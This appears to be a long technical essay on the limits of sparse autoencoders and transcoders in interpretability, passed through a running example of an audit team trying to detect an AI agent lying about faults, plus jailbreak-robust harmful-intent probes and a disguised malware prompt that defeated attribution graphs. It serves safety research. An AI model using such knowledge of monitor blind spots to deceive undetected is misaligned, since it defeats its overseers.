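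Suppose the audit team collects 2,000 new transcripts in which the agent denies a fault. In half of them, the agent's working notes mention the fault, so the denial is a lie, and in the rest the agent overlooked it. The team trains classifiers to tell these cases apart on 1,000 transcripts and tests them on the other 1,000, keeping all versions of the same scenario on one side of the split. For comparison, it trains classifiers to tell whether the task was a travel booking, which is true of half the transcripts. All the accuracies below are invented, and guessing would score 50%.

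| Input to the classifier | Lie or oversight | Travel booking or other task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 94% | 99% |
| Reconstruction | 81% | 99% |
| All latents | 80% | 99% |
| Best 16 latents | 76% | 98% |
| Best single latent | 61% | 97% |
| Error vector | 88% | 95% |

With 1,000 test transcripts, each accuracy is uncertain by up to about three points. The SAE has lost much of the difference between lies and oversights, since the classifier misclassifies 19% of the reconstructions but only 6% of the raw activations. What remains is spread across latents, because the best single latent does only slightly better than guessing. If that is the latent labelled "concealment", the team can no longer claim that it detects lies. The one-point gap in accuracy between the reconstruction and the full set of latents means little, because a classifier with 16,000 inputs and 1,000 examples is likely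 to overfit slightly.

The travel column shows why the error vector's score is hard to interpret alone. Information about travel is easy to read from the error, even though the reconstruction has lost none of it. Shrinkage can cause this: if every reconstruction were exactly 0.9 times the activation, the error would be 0.1 times the activation, and a suitably scaled classifier would do equally well on all three. A high score on the error therefore shows that the concept is present there, but only a drop in score from the raw activation to the reconstruction shows that information was lost.

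The team can get one more check without further training. If $w$ is the direction that the raw-activation classifier uses, then

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e(x)$$

so its score on every transcript divides exactly into a contribution from the reconstruction and a contribution from the error. Sorting transcripts by the second contribution brings up the ones that someone relying on the SAE is most likely to misjudge.

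### What happened on real tasks

The largest comparison is the study of 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on short texts and trained classifiers on the activations at the last token. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

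Someone who tries enough SAEs and reports only the best will find an advantage by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, and only then measured its performance on test data. They did this with five standard methods, then again with SAE classifiers added. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average test performance.

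The researchers had expected this. They hoped SAEs would help where data are poor, because a few meaningful latents leave less room for overfitting. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half the examples. On average, SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

SAE classifiers also often did worse on eight tasks where the test inputs were of a different kind from the training inputs. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase.

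Some apparent successes depended on a weak comparison. When SAE classifiers and standard methods both read only the last token, the SAE classifiers beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, but the standard methods still read only the last token. When the standard methods also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

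This study compared latents with raw activations, so it can't separate lost information from scattered information. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published work that also tested the reconstruction. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts used four kinds of jailbreak, and the final test used two others. Both sets also included requests that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

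A linear classifier on raw activations reached an AUC of at least 0.999 even on unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers using a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Those using around 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The test needs unfamiliar inputs, because a team that used only familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction kept everything it needed. Replacing the raw activation with Gemma Scope's reconstruction lowered the classifier's AUC by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. For the SAE with extra chat training, AUC fell by 0.0024 on familiar prompts and 0.039 on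 unfamiliar ones.

The larger loss could have two causes. On unfamiliar prompts, the reconstruction may lack the information, or it may contain it along a direction that the classifier didn't learn to use from familiar prompts. Training another classifier on some of the unfamiliar reconstructions would help distinguish these causes.

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic SAE research, citing these results and negative ones from other groups. Inspecting latents did help them notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. Correcting the data also improved the raw-activation classifier, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar faults in their datasets, but could find them with ordinary classifiers too.

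### Replies from defenders of SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that classifiers restricted to a few latents don't test whether an SAE has decomposed the activations correctly. Even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary classifier, because it isn't obvious that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few human concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues concede much the same point in their list of limitations. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose a classifier's latents based on their understanding of them.

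Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. He argued that either harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts or the SAEs failed to find it, and that in both cases the SAEs were of little help with an important task. He added that this was one of many results that had changed his mind.

Marks's objection seems right for classifiers that use a few latents, and the negative results can't show that SAEs found the wrong features. But the objection doesn't explain why a classifier does worse on the reconstruction, because that classifier could use any direction in the reconstruction. The reconstruction is the more important comparison for a claim that something is absent.

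Another reply in the same discussion was that the SAE may have found the network's own concept, which resembles harmful intent but differs from the benchmark's definition. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of human labels. This would be a better test for the audit too, although the near-perfect score on raw activations shows that the human concept was also easy to read from them.

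Work from 2026 has changed the explanation for SAEs' poor results more than the verdict on SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features to test decomposition directly, a test that Marks had said was missing. Three of the four types of SAE tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may be harder or easier to decompose than a real network's activations, but this result makes it less likely that the poor results come only from badly chosen tasks.

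Dorrell's theory may help explain failures on unfamiliar text. He derived conditions that the latents of an ideal dictionary must satisfy, and tested them on about 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2. He found no pairs of latents that violated the conditions on the kind of web text used in training or on English Wikipedia, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The check needs no labelled examples, so a team could use it to look for signs that a dictionary doesn't suit their data, although passing it doesn't show that the reconstruction preserves any particular concept.

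Peng and colleagues still defend SAEs as a way to search for unknown concepts, but they also point to a growing number of positive results on known ones, especially when cost matters. Newer designs alone may not improve results much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE released between 2023 and 2024 and found that newer types did only slightly better, a trend that was not statistically significant. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks, and suggest training SAEs directly for those tasks, even if this makes reconstruction worse.

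### Presence in the error and use by the network

If the audit team's classifier can distinguish lies from oversights using the error vector, then the vector contains that information, but the network may not use it. A classifier trained on one layer provides no evidence about what the later layers do.

The information may be left over from the input. In the audit, the agent's working notes mention the fault only when the agent is lying, and the activation before the answer could carry a trace of those words that doesn't affect the answer. The classifier may also have found a direction that is only correlated with the concept. A commenter on the DeepMind results reported that directions found by linear classifiers predicted well but didn't work for steering or ablation, while the difference between the two classes' average activations worked for both.

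Sun and colleagues found that even similar-looking directions can differ in how much they affect the model's predictions. Some dense latents lie in a part of the residual stream that has little direct effect on the next token. Ablating some of these latents clearly changed how uncertain the model's predictions were, while ablating others had a negligible effect, a difference that reading information from the latents would not have revealed.

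In the repair experiment by Engels and colleagues, adding parts of the error back improved the network's predictions, which shows that the network uses some of the information in the error. The experiment doesn't show which concepts were responsible for the improvement. To show that the agent uses the missing information about lying, the team would have to remove that information from the original activation and see whether the agent's answers change.

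The team needs that experiment before it can say that the missing direction helps to produce the lies. But to refute the claim that the network doesn't represent concealment when the latents are inactive, the team only needs to find concealment in the reconstruction error from those same transcripts.

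## Testing whether the network behaves the same with the reconstruction put in

Before removing single concepts from the network, the team can try a cruder experiment that needs no labels. It can splice the reconstruction into the network, as described earlier, and see how much the output changes. Because splicing removes the whole reconstruction error at once, the change shows how much the output depends on everything the SAE missed, but not which missing concept matters.

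### Measures of changed behaviour

The usual measure is the rise in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Some papers report it in nats (natural logarithm) and others in bits (base 2); one nat is about 1.44 bits. Delisle and Tan spliced SAEs into nine language models and found rises of between 0.080 and 0.238 nats. The smallest rise lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 8%, and the largest lowers it by about 21%. Handling the dominant direction PC1 separately reduced the rise by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by 11% or less in the other models.

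In GPT-2 Small, a lower FVU also came with a slightly larger rise in loss. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports 97.0% of variance explained at layer 3 and 92.1% at layer 9. Splicing in the reconstruction raised the loss from 3.3 nats to 3.48 at layer 3 and to 3.45 at layer 9.

Cross-entropy can also miss large changes, because improvements on some tokens cancel losses on others. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 in two places, and the spliced model gives it 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. The average loss is exactly the same, although both predictions have changed a lot. KL divergence doesn't have this problem, because it compares the full sets of probabilities at each position and is never negative:

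$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities that the original and spliced models give to token $t$. In the example, the average KL divergence is 0.24 nats if splicing leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged.

Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both models have the same most likely token. It is easy to understand but coarse, since changes too small to alter the top token don't affect it, and a switch between two almost equally likely tokens counts as a full disagreement.

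As with the FVU, the audit team needs these measures at the token before the answer, with separate figures for the denials. Suppose the spliced model gives the same answer as the original in 482 of the 500 transcripts, or 96%. It could match the original in 441 of the 450 other transcripts but only 41 of the 50 denials. In the remaining nine denials, the spliced model no longer denies the fault, so the team can't use it to study why the agent did. The team would also need to recheck the earlier ablation result. If splicing alone lowers the log-odds of "No" by 0.7 in those 60 transcripts, the SAE's own error changes the answer nearly as much as ablating the "concealment" latent did.

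### How a zeroed layer flatters "loss recovered"

Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called "loss recovered". *SAEBench* (2025) defines it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} = 1 - \frac{H^* - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's loss, $H^*$ is the spliced model's, and $H_0$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. A score of 1 means that splicing did no damage on average, and 0 means that the reconstruction was worth no more than zeros.

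Zeros are a very weak baseline. Setting the whole residual stream to zero deletes everything the network has computed about the text, so $H_0$ is huge and almost any reconstruction scores well. Suppose zeroing reduces a model to guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens, a loss of 10.8 nats. Delisle and Tan's SAE for GPT-2 would then score 98.8%, and their SAE for Pythia-6.9B would score 97.0%. The scores differ by only 1.8 percentage points, even though the second SAE raised the loss three times as much.

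*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to avoid zeros. Zeros can push the later layers into states they never normally reach and so exaggerate the effect of the ablation. The paper uses the mean activation as the baseline instead, as does *SharedSAE*. An SAE then gets credit only for what it captures beyond the mean, as it does when the FVU is centred.

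The next table shows how much the choice matters. The spliced losses come from Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's experiments on Llama-3-8B, where the original model had a loss of 5.29 bits. The scores assume that zeroing the layer leads to uniform guessing, with a loss of 16.97 bits, and that substituting the mean activation gives a loss of 10 bits, which is an invented figure.

| Layer | Spliced loss (bits) | Recovered, against zeros | Recovered, against the mean |
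|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.21 | 92% | 80% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 71% | 27% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 53% | −15% |

Depending on the baseline, the same SAE at layer 16 either recovers half the loss or does worse than a constant vector. A paper that gives only a percentage should state the baseline, but giving the three losses is better because readers can then calculate the percentage themselves.

### SAEs trained on the network's output

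Researchers can train an SAE directly to preserve the network's behaviour. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the reconstruction term in the loss with the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction put in. They trained only the SAE and kept the network's weights fixed.

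This worked well by the splicing measure. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small.

| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Putting in the end-to-end SAE's reconstruction worsens the network's performance by as much as putting in the ordinary SAE's, but the end-to-end SAE uses well under half as many active latents. The ordinary SAE, which is trained for reconstruction, evidently uses many of its latents to represent things that hardly affect the output. The end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE more data or a larger dictionary didn't close the gap.

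The end-to-end SAE had a serious drawback, though. Splicing it in moved the activations at every later layer much further from the original model's than splicing in the ordinary SAE did. The predictions were about the same, but the network seems to have computed them differently. Braun and colleagues had anticipated this, so they trained the SAE in the last row with an additional penalty on differences in later activations. Its errors in the later layers were close to the ordinary SAE's, and it kept most of the reduction in latents.

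For such SAEs, a good splicing score is partly a result of training for it, so it is weaker evidence that the latents match features. It is weak evidence for ordinary SAEs too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights throughout training. They did only modestly worse than fully trained SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points roughly matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them.

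Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept every latent's strength but randomly reassigned the strengths to decoder directions, and the damage from splicing rose sharply. This shows that the encoder and decoder have to fit each other, but as they point out, the damage would also rise with an uninterpretable dictionary.

### A bound on the network's loss

A splicing score applies only to the texts tested. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive a guarantee, which they call a certificate, for new text from the same source. They ask whether one can use measurements that go through the SAE to prove that the original network predicts well.

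Their inequality has three terms:

$$R(M) \;\le\; R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

$R(M)$ is the original network's average loss on all text from the source. $G$ is the pool of all latents that were active in a separate calibration sample. $R(h_G)$, called the proxy risk, is the average loss of the spliced model when it can use only latents in the pool. The loss gap $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original network and the unrestricted spliced model. The last term is a penalty for latents outside the pool. In it, $\eta$ is the probability that a new text activates such a latent, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss.

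On any text, the original network's loss is at most the spliced model's loss plus the absolute difference between the two losses. Restricting the spliced model to the pool affects it only on texts that need a latent outside the pool, where the loss changes by at most $\Delta$. Averaging over texts gives the inequality.

$\Delta$ is finite only if the loss has a maximum. Ordinary cross-entropy has no maximum, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average each model's predictions with uniform guessing, giving each equal weight, before computing the loss. For Llama-3-8B, this makes $\Delta$ about 16.97 bits.

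They estimate each term by running the models on $N$ held-out sequences of 32 tokens from web text. The proxy risk and the loss gap are simple averages, and $\eta$ is the share of sequences that need an uncovered latent. Since a sample can be lucky, they add a margin that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and makes the bound hold with 95% confidence. For the SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 sequences, the sum is

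$$\underbrace{6.206}_{\text{proxy risk}} + \underbrace{0.915}_{\text{loss gap}} + \underbrace{16.97 \times 0.0029}_{\text{uncovered latents}} + \underbrace{0.748}_{\text{sampling margin}} \approx 7.92 \text{ bits}$$

The third term is this small only when the calibration sample is large. With 2.24 million tokens, the pool contained 99.7% of the SAE's latents. With 0.28 million tokens, a quarter of the test sequences needed a latent that was not in the pool, and the bound rose to 12.05 bits.

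Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from uniform guessing. They also compute a stricter version, which holds for every possible pool of the same size at once, and use it to decide when a model passes. For each model, the table gives the results at the smallest sample they tried at which it passed. All losses are in bits.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
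|---|---|---|---|
| SAE's layer | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Test sequences | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |
| Original network's loss | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Spliced model's loss | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Bound | 9.18 | 8.34 | 8.24 |
| Stricter bound | 13.96 | 16.91 | 16.46 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |

The models differ in their SAEs and layers as well as their size, so the order in which they passed says nothing about size.

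### Early and late layers in Llama

For Llama-3-8B, the result depended heavily on the layer. With the SAE at layer 4, the spliced model agreed with the original on the most likely token 0.8% of the time, and the loss gap was 10.42 bits. At layer 30, agreement was 67.0% and the gap was 0.92 bits. Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not pass with any amount of test data, while layers 20 to 30 all eventually passed.

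Performance on standard tests followed the same trend. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, and guessing scores 25%. Llama's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 27.3% with the SAE at layer 4 and to 58.2% with the SAE at layer 30.

An error at an early layer could do more damage because the reconstruction is worse, or because more layers remain in which the error can grow. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and spliced computations immediately after the replacement and again after each further block of layers. In Llama, the difference at layers 4 and 8 was already noticeable at the start, grew severely within one or two blocks, and eventually exceeded 11 bits of KL divergence. At layers 12 to 20, it started smaller but kept accumulating. At layers 24 to 30, it started small and hardly grew. If only the number of remaining layers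 mattered, the differences just after the replacement would have been about equal. Llama's late layers therefore have both better reconstructions and less amplification. GPT-2 Small showed only weak differences between layers, so this pattern isn't general.

Some of the damage may come from the test itself. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest latents in every SAE so that the models would be comparable, but the SAE for Llama was built to use 192. Cutting that number to a third may have hurt the early layers most. They varied the limit at one layer of each model, and Llama was very sensitive to it. Llama needed about 774,000 test sequences to pass with 16 latents, 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128.

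The limit hurt GPT-2 Small much less, because its SAE at layer 6 normally has about 50 active latents. The SAE's developers measured a rise of about 0.14 nats (0.20 bits) using its own activation rule, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also found a rise of 0.20 bits using theirs.

He et al. tested their SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B using the SAEs' own rule and found a different pattern. In the residual stream, splicing did little damage in the first two layers, much more in the next few, and gradually less after that. Early layers can therefore be hard to replace, but Llama's near-total failure at layer 4 may be due as much to the limit of 64 as to the layer.

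### What the certificate leaves open

Being better than uniform guessing is a very low standard. If splicing makes predictions worse, the loss gap is at least as large as the rise in loss, and the proxy risk includes the same rise, so the rise enters the bound twice. With unlimited data and full coverage, a model like Llama could therefore pass if its loss rose by less than 5.84 bits, half the distance between 5.29 and 16.97 bits. A rise of 5.84 bits typically makes the correct token more than 50 times less likely. Layer 16 had a loss gap of 5.45 bits and agreed with the original on only 18% of top tokens, yet it failed only because of the penalty for uncovered latents.

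The guarantee isn't needed to show that the original network predicts well, because testing the network directly on 10,000 sequences gives a tighter bound (5.50 bits, compared with 7.92 through the SAE). Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and accept the looser bound as a consequence of going through the SAE. For most users, I think the measured loss gap and coverage are more informative than whether the final bound passes.

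The bound also covers only average loss, which rare latents hardly affect. In one check at layer 30 of Llama, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal excluded every latent that had appeared fewer than 50 times during calibration, leaving 86% of the dictionary. The spliced model's loss rose from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. A latent for concealment could easily be among the excluded 14%, and removing it would barely change the loss. Changing its label would have no effect on the loss, because the bound does not depend on what any latent means.

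The guarantee also assumes that new text comes from the same source as the test text. The bounds stayed below the level of uniform guessing when the researchers replaced 15% of tokens at random, but not when they used completely random tokens. An office agent's transcript fits neither case and is usually far longer than 32 tokens, so an audit team would have to sample sequences from its own deployment logs.

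### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

The splicing described so far replaces an activation at one layer. To trace a whole computation, researchers replace parts of the network at every layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder to do this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. MLPs are the sublayers that process each token position separately. Running the network with these predictions in place of its MLPs gives a replacement model.

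For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement model isn't equivalent to the original, and errors in early layers can compound in later ones.

They therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. It uses the original network's attention patterns and normalisation factors for that prompt, and adds back the reconstruction error as a constant at every layer and token position. Its output then matches the original network's exactly, but as with splicing, adding back the error would produce an exact match with any dictionary.

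An attribution graph shows how this local model arrives at its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the errors. Each edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation traced back from the output stops when it reaches one.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Researchers first take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes.

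Completeness can be high while replacement is much lower. If every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.90 however long the chain is. But after five steps, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt.

Recent results are similar. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Layer TopK* and scored them on 100 prompts. The best transcoder had a completeness score of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62, so 38% of the influence on the output came from error nodes. Its average FVU was 0.27.

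The number of steps also complicates comparisons between methods. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer graphs have shorter paths. On another prompt, they averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer graphs. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. This rough calculation suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher for replacement mainly because its explanations are shorter, which is an advantage only if the network's own computation is equally short.

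Having more active latents also raises the replacement score. One of Zhuo and colleagues' transcoders had the worst FVU of the four they compared but the second-best replacement score. They attribute that score to its 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 or fewer in the others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of the network's own neurons has no reconstruction error and a perfect replacement score of 1.0, but nobody could read such a graph. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders in that comparison scored higher than a similar number of neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. Reports of a replacement score should therefore include the number of active units, and preferably the score for the same number of neurons.

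Published graphs usually leave out more than these scores suggest, because researchers remove weak nodes to make the graphs readable. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, but at their default setting it had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

Average scores also hide complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to write password-stealing malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. The prompts a safety team most wants to understand are typically unlike ordinary text, as this one was. The audit team should therefore compute both scores on its own denials. Even high scores there would show only how much the latents cover. *Turn-Averaged SAEs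 for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that testing whether individual edges are accurate requires interventions.

### The same output from a different mechanism

Even without any reconstruction error, a replacement can compute its output differently from the network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this in a very small case, in an informal note that asks readers to treat its results as preliminary. The network to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one, using two neurons per number:

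$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered the network's ReLU neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a latent for that input, although the network processes it like any other. Sparsity training favors this because the transcoder can handle the repeated input with one active latent instead of three.

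A simplified version, constructed here for illustration, shows what can go wrong. It has three inputs that are never negative, so the correct output equals the input. For each position $i$, the transcoder has one latent with strength $\text{ReLU}(x_i - \text{the sum of the other two})$ that writes only to output $i$. A fourth latent has strength $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes to all three outputs.

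| Input | Correct output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the test data contain only inputs like those in the first two rows, the transcoder has an FVU of zero and splicing it in changes nothing. The third row changes the first input slightly, which affects only the first output in the network but all three in the transcoder. The last row combines familiar values in a new way, and the transcoder fails completely.

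Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a training penalty when small changes to the input affect the transcoder's output and the network's output differently. In the toy model, this removed the latent for the repeated input, though some other latents remained slightly off. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real network, because superposition would add many small effects that aren't worth imitating.

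Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the steps a network takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a transcoder can rewrite a toy network's multi-step computation as a sum of single-step computations that give the same result. The cause is again sparsity, since the penalty barely rises when a latent in an early layer writes to every later layer. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B fits this account, averaging 13.8 active latents in layer 3 and only 0.9 in the last layer. If the same thing happens in large models, some of the short paths that raise replacement scores skip steps that the network takes.

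Olah thinks SAEs are less vulnerable to this problem because an SAE describes what an activation contains, not how the network computes. This reasoning applies to the claim that the network represents concealment, but not to the claim that it uses that representation to produce its answer.

Ameisen and colleagues checked their method by making the same small changes inside the local replacement model and the original network and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. The match in direction was slightly worse for larger dictionaries, even though they had lower reconstruction error.

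## Checking that latents are reproducible and mean what their labels say

The audit team's claim depends on what its "concealment" latent means and on whether a second training run would have produced the same latent. The splicing tests don't check either. The latent was labeled automatically and comes from a single training run.

### Matching latents between dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 512 in one SAE doesn't correspond to latent 512 in another. To compare two dictionaries for the same layer, researchers compute the cosine similarity between each decoder direction in one and each decoder direction in the other. The simplest rule matches each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs latents one to one to maximise the average similarity. In practice the two rules nearly always produce the same matches.

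A pair usually counts as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activation space, the closest of 16,384 random directions to any given direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.14, so 0.7 is far above chance. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart. The threshold is also a convention, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, based on exploratory analysis. It is therefore best to report the share of matches at several thresholds.

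Matching single directions can miss agreement between groups of them. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No similarity exceeds 0.67, so nothing matches, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. To detect this, researchers take the $r$ leading directions of a group of latents in run A and measure how much of the corresponding group in run B lies within them:

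$$\text{share} = \frac{\|P_A X_B\|_F^2}{\|X_B\|_F^2}$$

The columns of $X_B$ are run B's decoder directions, $P_A$ projects onto run A's leading directions, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The share is 1 in the example. A random $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space would give a share of about $r/d$, so when $r$ is large, a high share is only weak evidence that the runs agree.

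The same methods work for SAEs that differ in size, sparsity or training text, if researchers change one thing at a time and use different random seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, according to Google DeepMind, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement among those SAEs may therefore overstate how reproducible their latents are.

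### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Larger dictionaries and more latents active at once lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight.

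Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. The average was about 75%, which is the figure to set beside Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, though the studies differ in model, layer type and dictionary size, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder directions. Most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The balance depended on the type of SAE:

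| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents recurring in at least 95% of runs | Latents recurring in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training doesn't solve the problem. The share of TopK latents that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

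The unstable latents mattered less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable and unstable latents from the reconstruction, using four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. This can be consistent with Delisle and Tan's finding that the few most important latents in GPT-2 often fail to recur, since a random sample would contain hardly any of those. The labels also differed, with "substring" appearing in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, and "phrase" in 4% and 32%, respectively.

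When Gerasimov and colleagues compared subspaces, most of the disagreement between runs disappeared. The leading directions of one run's unstable latents described the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own leading directions did. They showed how this can happen using artificial activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but their latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can divide up a crowded plane in many ways.

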